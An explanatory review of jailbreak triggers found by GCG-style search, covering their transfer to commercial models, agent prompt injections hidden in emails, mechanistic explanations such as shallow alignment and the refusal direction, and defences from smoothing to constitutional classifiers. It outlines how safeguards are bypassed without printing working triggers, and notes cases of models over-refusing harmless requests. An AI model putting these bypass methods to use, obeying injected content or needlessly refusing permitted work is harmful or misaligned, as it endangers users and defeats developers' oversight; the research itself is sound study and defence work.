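- **The length of the search.** In their main experiment, Meade and colleagues ran GCG for about 1,730 rounds on average, which may have caused overfitting. But the triggers from 500 rounds also failed on Llama 2.
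- **The requests.** The main experiment used a more varied set of requests, but the replication used random ones, as in the original study.

Meade and colleagues therefore attribute their different conclusion to the wider range of models they tested. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. Zou and colleagues had told OpenAI about the attack before publishing it, so the company may have changed GPT-4 in the meantime.

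Luck may explain some of the remaining differences. Huang and colleagues found that fewer than 10 percent of triggers built for a single request were both universal and transferable. If the share were 10 percent, a researcher who built three triggers would have a $0.9^3 \approx 73$ percent chance of finding none of this kind, while one who built 50 would almost certainly find at least one. A study that averages over three triggers can therefore reach a very different conclusion about the same search method than a study that reports the best of 50.

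Meade and colleagues softened their wording between versions. They replaced the 2024 title, "Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal", with a neutral one in 2025, and changed "do not transfer universally" to "do not transfer consistently". They add that transferable triggers for preference-trained models may exist, and that their results show only that such triggers are hard to find reliably with GCG. In the final version, they also test two other search methods, whose triggers transferred just as inconsistently.

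### Higher transfer rates on 2024 models

A 2024 study, *Don't Say No*, reported no successful transfer to the GPT-4, Claude or Gemini families, either with GCG or with its own method. Huang and colleagues got much better results with a search that also suppresses refusals. They built 50 triggers on Llama 3 alone, chose the best one, and tested it on 50 new requests:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
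|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GCG with refusal suppression | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| Search from handwritten text | 72% | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| Search from handwritten text with refusal suppression | 90% | 52% | 76% | 86% |

The attack in the last row also succeeded on 54 percent of requests to o1-mini and 66 percent of those to o3-mini, two models that reason at length before answering. On a different set of requests, its success rate on GPT-4o fell from 76 to 56 percent.

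The highest rates depend partly on human writing. On GPT-4o, a search that started from a handwritten jailbreak reached 56 percent without refusal suppression, while the fully automatic search reached 22 percent with refusal suppression. The 22 percent figure is fairer for triggers found entirely by search, and it is still eleven times GCG's rate.

How well a trigger transfers also depends on the model used to build it. An earlier version of the study, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, reports that the best ordinary GCG trigger built on Llama 2 succeeded on 50 percent of requests to GPT-3.5, compared with 20 percent for the best one built on Llama 3. Ball and colleagues found that triggers built on Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on a Qwen model than triggers built on the Qwen model worked on Llama 3.2.

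### Tests on newer models

GCG has had less success against newer models, even with access to their weights. Tan and colleagues attacked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, directly and succeeded on 4.0 percent of AdvBench requests and 12.3 percent of requests for harmful code. They used a short search of 200 rounds with only 100 candidates in each, so a longer search might have succeeded more often.

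*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested whether triggers built on small open models transfer to GPT-5. The attacks were prompt injections hidden in content that an AI agent read, such as emails. A program, rather than a judge model, checked whether the agent had taken the action the attacker wanted, such as sending a message.

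GCG succeeded 24.1 percent of the time on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but triggers optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Attacks built for many tasks did at least as well as those built for a single task, and also worked on tasks not used in the search. As with the 2023 jailbreaks, it was easier to make one attack work on many tasks than on many models.

Commercial models can be vulnerable to other attacks even when triggers fail to transfer to them. In the same study, injections that a language model wrote and revised specifically for GPT-5 succeeded about 5 percent of the time. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 28 jailbreaks on Claude models ranging in capability from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and found that the most advanced ones barely reduced the quality of the models' answers.

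## Why do triggers work?

GCG finds tokens that make a forbidden answer more likely, but it does not explain why a model trained to refuse responds to them. Researchers had already asked a similar question about adversarial images. Small changes add up in a linear classifier, so a faint pattern can change the label, but this does not explain why classifiers depend on such patterns.

The best-known answer in vision points to the training data. Explanations of triggers concentrate on safety training and on the model's internal workings.

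### Useful patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that a classifier learns any pattern that helps it predict the label, whether or not people can see it. They call such a pattern a feature and represent it as a function $f$ that gives each picture a number, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, they define useful and robust features as follows:

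$$\text{useful:} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \geq \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust:} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, and the infimum (inf) gives the worst case over those changes. Suppose furriness and a faint texture both equal 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and the attacker can shift furriness by only 0.1 but the texture by 3. Furriness still predicts the label, but a dog's texture value can fall to −2, which indicates a cat. The texture is therefore a useful but non-robust feature.

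To test whether classifiers use such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained one on pictures with deliberately wrong labels:

1. They took a training picture, such as a dog, and chose a target class, such as "cat".
2. They altered the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it "cat". To a person it still showed a dog.
3. They stored the picture with the label "cat", and treated the rest of the training set in the same way.
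4. They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

If the alterations were meaningless, the new classifier should have learned nothing useful about real cats. It did much better than that. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10 percent, and on a simplified version of ImageNet:

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
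|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the stricter test. If every dog has the label "cat", a classifier that relies on visible shapes will learn to call dogs cats and will fail on ordinary pictures. The new classifier still recognised many real cats, so the alterations must have contained patterns that real cats share.

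This would also explain why adversarial images transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so an attack on those features fools them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

### Objections to the wrong-label experiment

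The alterations might have contained faint traces of visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, checked this by training a linear classifier on robust features alone. With the random-label pictures, the classifier scored 23.5 percent on CIFAR-10, so visible features explain some of the original result. With the fixed labels it scored 6.8 percent, which is worse than guessing, so visible features don't explain the result of the stricter test.

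Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. The attack changed pictures so that one network would give a wrong label while ten others still gave the right one. The resulting examples fooled the target network 98.6 percent of the time, but they transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with a transfer rate of 52.1 percent for ordinary projected gradient descent. When Nakkiran repeated the wrong-label experiment with these examples, the new classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures was 2.5 percent.

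Nakkiran also trained a network to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, with 10 percent of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel value, but changes of 0.01 fooled the network on almost every square. The network was fragile because it had memorised the wrong labels, and stopping training early prevented this.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never attributed all adversarial examples to useful features. They also pointed out that, as their theory would predict, Nakkiran's examples did not transfer and a new classifier learned nothing from them.

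Another objection, from Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, is that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training. They tested both robust and non-robust features with training methods that do not use labels, such as diffusion models, which learn to restore noisy pictures. On a small version of ImageNet, non-robust features alone gave 64.5 percent of the usual accuracy with ordinary supervised training, but only 14.1 percent with a diffusion model. Robust features gave 88.0 and 86.1 percent.

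### Overlapping features

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that adversarial examples arise from how a network stores features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works on ordinary inputs because only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If a feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 others, activating each of the others by 0.1 raises the first feature by $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.5$.

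Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, makes networks easier to attack. In small networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions, more superposition generally made attacks easier, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, also showed less superposition by an indirect measure. However, Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not show that it causes the vulnerability there.

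*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines this account with the one by Ilyas and colleagues. It proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, so it has fewer features to pack together. On a synthetic dataset with known non-robust features, the network dropped exactly those.

### Conflicts and gaps in safety training

For a jailbroken chat model, an explanation has to say why its refusal failed.

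Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons that jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives, where an attacker sets a model's other training objectives against safety. The second is mismatched generalisation, where an attacker writes a request in a form that safety training did not cover.

They tested these ideas on 32 harmful requests, using variants of each attack as controls. The table shows how often the models complied:

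| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3% | 0% |
| Instruction to begin with an agreeable phrase | 22% | 0% |
| Instruction to begin with "Hello!" | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against the usual wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Request and reply in Base64, a way of encoding text | 34% | 38% |

The controls support the competing objectives explanation for GPT-4, since the agreeable phrase worked better than a neutral greeting and the rules worked only in one direction. The Base64 result supports mismatched generalisation. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, complied with only 3 percent of the encoded requests, mostly because it could not read them. GPT-4's greater ability created a new weakness, because it could read the requests but often failed to refuse them.

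Wei and colleagues wrote their attacks by hand or with a language model's help and could not inspect the models' training, so their results are indirect evidence about triggers found by search. Both of their explanations still plausibly apply. Competing objectives may play a role because GCG searches for triggers that make the model begin its reply affirmatively, and mismatched generalization may play a role because safety training is unlikely to include many requests that end in gibberish.

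Later papers still rely on this account. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attacks a model can resist individually. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis but says the specific reasons safeguards fail "remain insufficiently understood".

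### Safety training that affects only the opening

The model in the pancake example was unlikely to begin a recipe, but likely to continue one once it had begun. Each of the three tokens after "Sure" had a probability of 0.9, so a trigger that raised the probability of "Sure" from 0.01 to 0.97 would raise the probability of the whole four-token opening to 0.71. If safety training had also lowered the probability of each later token to 0.1, the same trigger would raise the probability of the opening to only 0.001.

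Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that real models resemble the first case, which they call shallow safety alignment. In their tests, Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of a set of harmful requests, but to only 2.1 percent when they made its replies begin "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training could therefore achieve most of its apparent effect by changing only the first few words.

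They then compared models before and after alignment on the same harmful answers. At each token $k$ of an answer $y$ to a request $x$, they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{aligned}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{aligned}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{base}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

$v$ runs over the vocabulary, $\pi_{base}$ and $\pi_{aligned}$ are the models before and after alignment, and $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far. Suppose there are only two possible first tokens, and alignment raises the probability of "Sorry" from 0.05 to 0.99. The divergence is then about 2.9. If alignment changes a later token's probability only from 0.92 to 0.90, the divergence is about 0.003. In Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

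Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to stop a harmful answer once it has begun. People who write example replies do not start a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful beginning, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

Qi and colleagues tested their explanation by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which the reply often began harmfully and then turned into a refusal. The table shows attack success rates before and after this training:

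| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |

After the training, attacks that supply the opening of the response almost never succeeded, but GCG still succeeded almost one time in five. Shallow alignment therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of GCG's success on this model.

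Later studies support and refine this account. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages of increasing difficulty. A measure of how strongly the models suppressed unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100 rose to 9.0, compared with 3.3 under standard DPO, and the models better resisted attacks that supply the start of the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' activations still indicate harm far into a harmful reply. Inserting the template tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn makes this signal clearest. A model may therefore keep writing a harmful answer even though its activations contain enough information to identify the answer as harmful.

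### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in a model's activations. They averaged the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, then subtracted:

$$r = \mu_{harmful} - \mu_{harmless}$$

If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), $r$ would be (2, 0), and the first number would indicate how inclined the model was to refuse. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but changing them along one direction was still enough to alter refusals in all 13 open chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Removing this direction from the activations made the models comply with many harmful requests they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B would not list the health benefits of yoga because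 yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

They then examined one trigger on the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, using 128 harmful requests. The refusal direction was strongly active for the requests alone. It stayed strongly active when a random suffix as long as the trigger was added, so strange text alone was not enough to suppress refusal. With the trigger, its activation fell to about the level seen for harmless requests.

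Arditi and colleagues also examined the model's attention heads, each of which draws on information from earlier tokens in its own way when the model processes a later one. When the trigger was added, the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their focus from the harmful request to the trigger.

This part of the study covers only one trigger and one small model. It also appears to conflict with earlier work, which found that suffixes left a model's representation of harmfulness largely unchanged. Both findings can be true if recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, but Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction they identified might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

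*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted the refusal direction again from two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and checked that adding or removing it had the expected effects. There is less new evidence about triggers. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that certain suffix tokens affected refusal features in much the same way as features representing harm did. Its suffixes came from another source because GCG was ineffective on both of the models it studied.

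### Triggers that drown out the request

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied attention using far more triggers. They used GCG to build 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. They focused on the template tokens between the user's message and the reply.

When researchers stopped these template tokens from using information from the suffix, nearly all the successful attacks failed. The suffix might have mattered only because it made the model begin with an affirmative opening, so they repeated the test with that opening already supplied. For most suffixes, blocking the same information still made more than 60 percent of the attacks fail.

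The reverse experiment took 300 failed attacks and replaced their attention outputs at the template tokens with those from successful attacks on the same requests. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

To measure how much each part of a prompt contributes, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output $Y$ at the last template token into contributions $Y_T$ from different parts:

$$D_T = \frac{\langle Y_T, Y \rangle}{\|Y\|^2}$$

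The scores for all parts add up to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0.5, −0.5) and everything else (0.5, −0.5). The total is (4, 0), so the suffix's score is $12/16 = 0.75$ and the request's is only 0.125.

GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other suffixes, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the request's contribution almost disappeared in some layers. Suffixes with higher scores also tended to work on more requests. The rank correlation was 0.55 in the strongest layer, which leaves much of the variation unexplained. The link remained among attacks that ended in refusal, so success itself was not producing the high scores.

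In a further test, weakening the strongest 1 percent of the contributions from the user's message to the template tokens reduced GCG's success rate from 60 percent to 9.3 percent on Gemma2, 16.3 percent on Qwen2.5 and 23.7 percent on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. All three models are small, and the analysis measures how strong the suffix's influence is but doesn't identify what information the suffix adds.

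### Are triggers nonsense to the model?

Models can extract meaning from text that looks like gibberish to people. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a search similar to GCG to rewrite ordinary sentences as garbled strings that models could translate back. They then asked the models questions about the garbled text. Some questions were about invented things, so a model could not answer from memory, and others were simple arithmetic problems.

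A garbled problem about starfish still contained "7", "starfish" and "arms", so a model might have picked out keywords. As a control, Duan and colleagues shuffled the original words and inserted symbols. The table shows average accuracy for five models that they had not used in the search, including GPT-4o:

| Text | Invented facts | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Garbled by the search | 80% | 54% |
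| Shuffled, with symbols added | 54% | 27% |

The models understood the garbled text much better than the shuffled words, so the search had preserved more than keywords. Two models without chat training also answered some of the arithmetic questions correctly, which suggests that the ability comes from pretraining. This is consistent with mismatched generalisation, because a model could understand such text without having learned to refuse requests written in it.

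Duan and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 instructions rewritten in this way. These models won about half of their comparisons with models trained on ordinary instructions. The experiment resembles the wrong-label one, but it is weaker evidence that the models learned anything from the strange inputs, because Llama-3-8B scored higher on one set of common-sense questions after training on blank instructions (60.4 percent) than after training on garbled ones (57.9 percent).

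The study's search rewarded strings that preserved a sentence's meaning, whereas GCG rewards only an affirmative opening to the model's reply, so the study does not show that jailbreak triggers have meaning. Some triggers seem to convey something, such as those that made Qwen models write about Marvel characters or fitness. *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) also argues that adversarial suffixes can contain meaningful features, such as a preference for a certain style of reply. Other triggers may work without any meaning a person could state, much as "championship" made a classifier predict contradictions.

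These cases are hard to tell apart because a string that looks irrelevant may contain a hidden instruction. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) tests whether irrelevant prompts can steer language models, using mixtures of gibberish and English. To keep the prompts irrelevant, its instructions for generating them forbid hidden advice about giving correct answers.

### Would better training remove triggers?

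The four explanations of why triggers work on language models are largely compatible because they describe different stages of the same failure. Safety training doesn't cover every input, and it mainly affects the opening of a reply. A trigger dominates attention just before the reply begins, which is when the refusal direction weakens and the model starts to comply. Little in its training makes it stop after that point.

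However, no study has traced this whole sequence for a large set of triggers. Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that suffixes still mattered when the researchers supplied the affirmative opening themselves, so a trigger must do more than get the model past its first few words.

The accounts differ more in what they predict about future models. Shallow alignment gives the most reason for optimism, since developers can train models to recover after they begin a harmful response. Mismatched generalisation implies that triggers would become rarer if safety training covered everything a model can understand. Wei and colleagues warn that making models larger will not achieve this on its own, because larger models gain new abilities that safety training must also cover.

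Competing objectives would remain even if safety training had perfect coverage, because the model would still have to balance helpfulness against safety. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers may have to build human values into pretraining instead of adding them afterwards. The refusal direction and the attention results describe how current models fail, so we cannot predict from them alone whether models trained differently would fail the same way. But Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction both in models aligned by fine-tuning and in models aligned by preference optimisation, so choosing between those two methods does not remove it.

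The explanations from vision divide in a similar way. Cleaner labels and less memorisation should remove the kind of fragility that Nakkiran found in the black and white squares, but not non-robust features, which make a classifier more accurate on ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues therefore expect adversarial examples to persist unless training explicitly discourages classifiers from using those features.

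## Do defences built for image classifiers work for language models?

Researchers have adapted three main defences against adversarial images to language models:

| Defence | For images | For text |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Train on altered pictures | Train against changes to the model's internal states |
| Smoothing | Take a vote over noisy copies of a picture | Take a vote over altered copies of a message |
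| Detection | Look for traces of a perturbation | Look for improbable text |

All three can help against triggers, but they work less well against attacks written in ordinary language. Developers of language models also have defences better suited to generated text, including classifiers that block harmful user messages and model replies.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks a classifier while training it and teaches it the correct labels for the altered pictures. Mądry and colleagues express the goal as a minimum over a maximum. For $n$ training pictures, it is

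$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \; L_\theta(x_i + \delta_i, \, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ is its correct label, $\delta_i$ is the attacker's change to the picture, $\varepsilon$ is the budget, and $L_\theta$ is the loss of a network with weights $\theta$. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging permitted change, and the outer minimum is the developer's problem of choosing weights that keep the loss low even after that change.

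Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a deep network, so training alternates between approximate solutions. For each batch of pictures, the program alters the pictures with projected gradient descent (PGD), then adjusts the weights to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10, so each weight update took about eight gradient computations instead of one.

Adversarial training requires a strong attack and a large network. A network trained on large one-step perturbations learned to handle those pictures but had no resistance to projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack. A small network that could learn the task from unmodified pictures gave every picture the same label when trained against PGD.

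Adversarial training also makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered pictures. The CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2 percent on them with normal training and about eight points lower after adversarial training.

Later networks do better on both counts. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests them with a standard set of attacks. The top entry comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

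| Network | Unaltered pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

After years of work, the best network on the leaderboard still misclassifies more than a quarter of images after changes that people would hardly notice.

Its accuracy on unaltered pictures appears only about one point lower than a normally trained network's, but it is a much larger network and its developers used 300 million extra synthetic images. In a broader comparison, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks scored on average 12.0 percentage points below the best ordinary network and 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the second gap was 17.5 points.

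### Training against changes to internal states

Adversarial training is harder with text than with images because finding each attack to train on takes so long. GCG can need 256,000 exact loss evaluations to find one adversarial suffix, and the developer would have to keep searching for new suffixes as training changed the model's weights.

Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids the search through tokens. The program changes the model's activations directly, so it can follow a gradient as it would with pixels. Let $h_\theta$ be the part of the model that turns a prompt into activations at some layer, and $g_\theta$ the part that turns those activations into a reply. The goal becomes

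$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} L\left(g_\theta(h_\theta(x) + \delta), y\right) \right]$$

For a forbidden request $x$, the desired reply $y$ is a refusal. The program finds the change $\delta$ that makes the refusal least likely, then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses anyway.

Suppose a model refuses whenever a certain activation is above 0, and a request for a pancake recipe sets it to 2. An attack with a budget of $\varepsilon = 3$ can lower the activation to −1, and the model complies. Training might raise the activation to 5 for such requests, so the same attack could lower it only to 2 and the model would still refuse. The developer also has to train on harmless requests, or the model may learn to refuse those too.

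This method restores a perturbation budget, but the budget limits changes to the activations, not what a user may type. A new suffix might move the activations much further than $\varepsilon$, and many of the permitted changes correspond to no text. Schwinn and colleagues note that attacks on internal states may be unrealistic because they require the model's weights, which makes them mainly a tool for developers. The training is useful if it also stops real text attacks, which only tests with text can show.

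### Smoothing and guarantees

If PGD fails to fool a classifier, a stronger attack might still succeed. Some defences therefore come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no permitted change to the input can alter the classifier's answer. Schwinn and colleagues describe an attack as a lower bound on how bad the worst case is, and a certificate as an upper bound.

Randomised smoothing, in the form Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, provides robustness certificates for large networks. It adds different random noise to many copies of a picture, has the classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the original picture hardly affects the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot change many of the labels.

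If the winning label has probability $p > 0.5$ under normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, no change with an $\ell_2$ distance below

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius $R$ is $0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.74, so this certificate covers only a small part of what the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget allows.

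Image classifiers with proven robustness to perturbations of the usual size lose much of their accuracy on unaltered pictures. One network on RobustBench is provably robust on 32.24 percent of the test pictures and keeps 32.64 percent accuracy under the standard attacks, so its true robustness is known almost exactly. But it classifies only 44.73 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. Schwinn and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to prove for language models, which are much larger.

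Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, applied the idea of smoothing to jailbreaks. They had found that triggers are brittle, so changing a few characters often stops them from working. SmoothLLM uses this in four steps:

1. It makes several copies of the user's message and randomly changes some of the characters in each.
2. It gets the model's reply to every copy.
3. It checks which replies look like successful jailbreaks.
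4. It takes a majority vote and returns one of the replies from the winning side.

If a trigger fails on each altered copy with probability $\alpha$, the chance that it fails on most of $N$ copies is

$$P = \sum_{t > N/2} \binom{N}{t} \alpha^t (1 - \alpha)^{N - t}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, voting over five altered copies raises the defence's success rate to 94 percent, from 80 percent with a single copy. If the trigger is harder to disrupt and $\alpha$ is only 0.3, voting lowers the success rate from 30 percent to 16 percent.

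SmoothLLM's formula guarantees much less than an image certificate, which covers every change within its radius, whatever attack produced it. The formula depends on how brittle a particular trigger is, so it gives no guarantee against a jailbreak written as a story that still makes sense with a few typing errors. Even a proof that covered every small edit to a refused request would not solve the problem, because the attacker isn't limited to small edits and can add 20 tokens or write an entirely new message.

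In experiments, SmoothLLM resisted GCG and three other automated attacks. Robey and colleagues report that it also resisted versions of GCG adapted to the defence. They found a small but "non-negligible" loss in ordinary performance. The defence also requires the model to generate several replies to each message.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random typing errors with rewrites that keep the meaning, and trains a small network to choose the kind of rewrite. In tests on three models and three attacks, this method balanced safety and ordinary performance better than the other defences tried. The paper also uses the rewrites to interpret the nonsense strings that GCG finds.

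### Filters for improbable text

Early detectors for adversarial images looked for traces of tiny perturbations, but Schwinn and colleagues describe them as largely ineffective. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He and colleagues designed attacks that also got past every combination of detectors they tested, with little distortion.

A nonsense trigger is much easier to notice than a faint pattern of pixels. A filter can use a language model to calculate how predictable a message is and reject it if the text is too strange. The usual measure is perplexity:

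$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. With invented probabilities, and treating each word as one token, two endings for a request for a pancake recipe might score as follows:

| Ending | Token probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| with fresh blueberries please | 0.1, 0.05, 0.2, 0.1 | 10 |
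| Tuesday maple violin seven | 0.0002, 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.00005 | 10,000 |

A filter that rejects any text with a perplexity above 1,000 would accept the first ending and reject the second. But it has to check short stretches of text separately. If the nonsense follows 12 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 10, the perplexity of the whole message is only about 56, so a filter that checked the message as a whole would accept it.

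Perplexity filters need little compute because the language model processes each message only once and generates no text. They can catch the gibberish that a plain GCG search tends to produce, but they miss triggers that read like ordinary prose, as well as role-play and other handwritten jailbreaks. A stricter threshold would catch more of these but also block more harmless messages, such as ones that contain computer code, serial numbers or bad spelling.

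### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker acts on the harmful reply instead of the prompt. Andy Zou, first author of the GCG paper, and other researchers proposed the method in 2024. They trained a model to redirect its activations when it starts to produce forbidden content, which stops it from continuing coherently.

The training program compares the new model's activations $h_\theta$ with those of an unchanged copy, $h_0$. Leaving out the factors that balance the two terms, the loss is

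$$\mathcal{L} = \max\left(0, \cos\left(h_0(x_{harm}), h_\theta(x_{harm})\right)\right) + \left\| h_0(x_{safe}) - h_\theta(x_{safe}) \right\|_2$$

The first term is lowest when the old and new activations for harmful text are at right angles or point in opposite directions. The second term keeps the activations for harmless text as they were. Suppose a developer forbids pancake recipes but permits omelette recipes, and the original model represents a pancake recipe as (3, 4). If training changes this to (4, −3), the two vectors are at right angles, so their cosine is 0 and so is the first term. The model can no longer use its old representation to write the pancake recipe. An omelette recipe should keep its original vector.

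Adversarial training prepares a model for a particular kind of attack, whereas a circuit breaker should stop harmful output whatever attack prompted it. It can also interrupt a reply that has already begun with "Sure", which ordinary safety training often fails to do. But its success depends on the examples of harmful and harmless text used to train it, because the model has to distinguish forbidden content from similar permitted content.

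### Classifiers that screen messages and replies

Developers can also leave the chatbot as it is and put separate classifiers around it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Anthropic, which develops Claude. One classifier reads the user's message. Another reads the reply as Claude writes it, estimates after each token whether the full reply will be harmful, and can stop it midway.

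The "constitution" lists permitted and forbidden subjects in plain language. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes example conversations on each subject. A program then varies them with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks, and the developers train the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, they can edit the list and generate new examples.

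This arrangement makes a trigger less useful because, even if the trigger gets Claude to comply, the forbidden answer still appears in the reply, where the second classifier can recognise it. Sharma and colleagues list GCG among the attacks that this classifier helps to stop.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted as a success if a grading program found that it had at least half as much relevant detail as the average answer from a model without safeguards.

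The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. The researchers also think many of the best reports mainly exploited the grading program, for example with long answers that happened to mention the expected details.

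The prototype was too strict to release because it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude's website. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, using smaller classifiers and many more examples of harmless subjects. In automated tests about chemical weapons, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to less than 5 percent. It refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary conversations and increased the computation needed to run Claude by 23.7 percent. But the human attackers had not targeted this version, so the strongest evidence of robustness applies only to the prototype.

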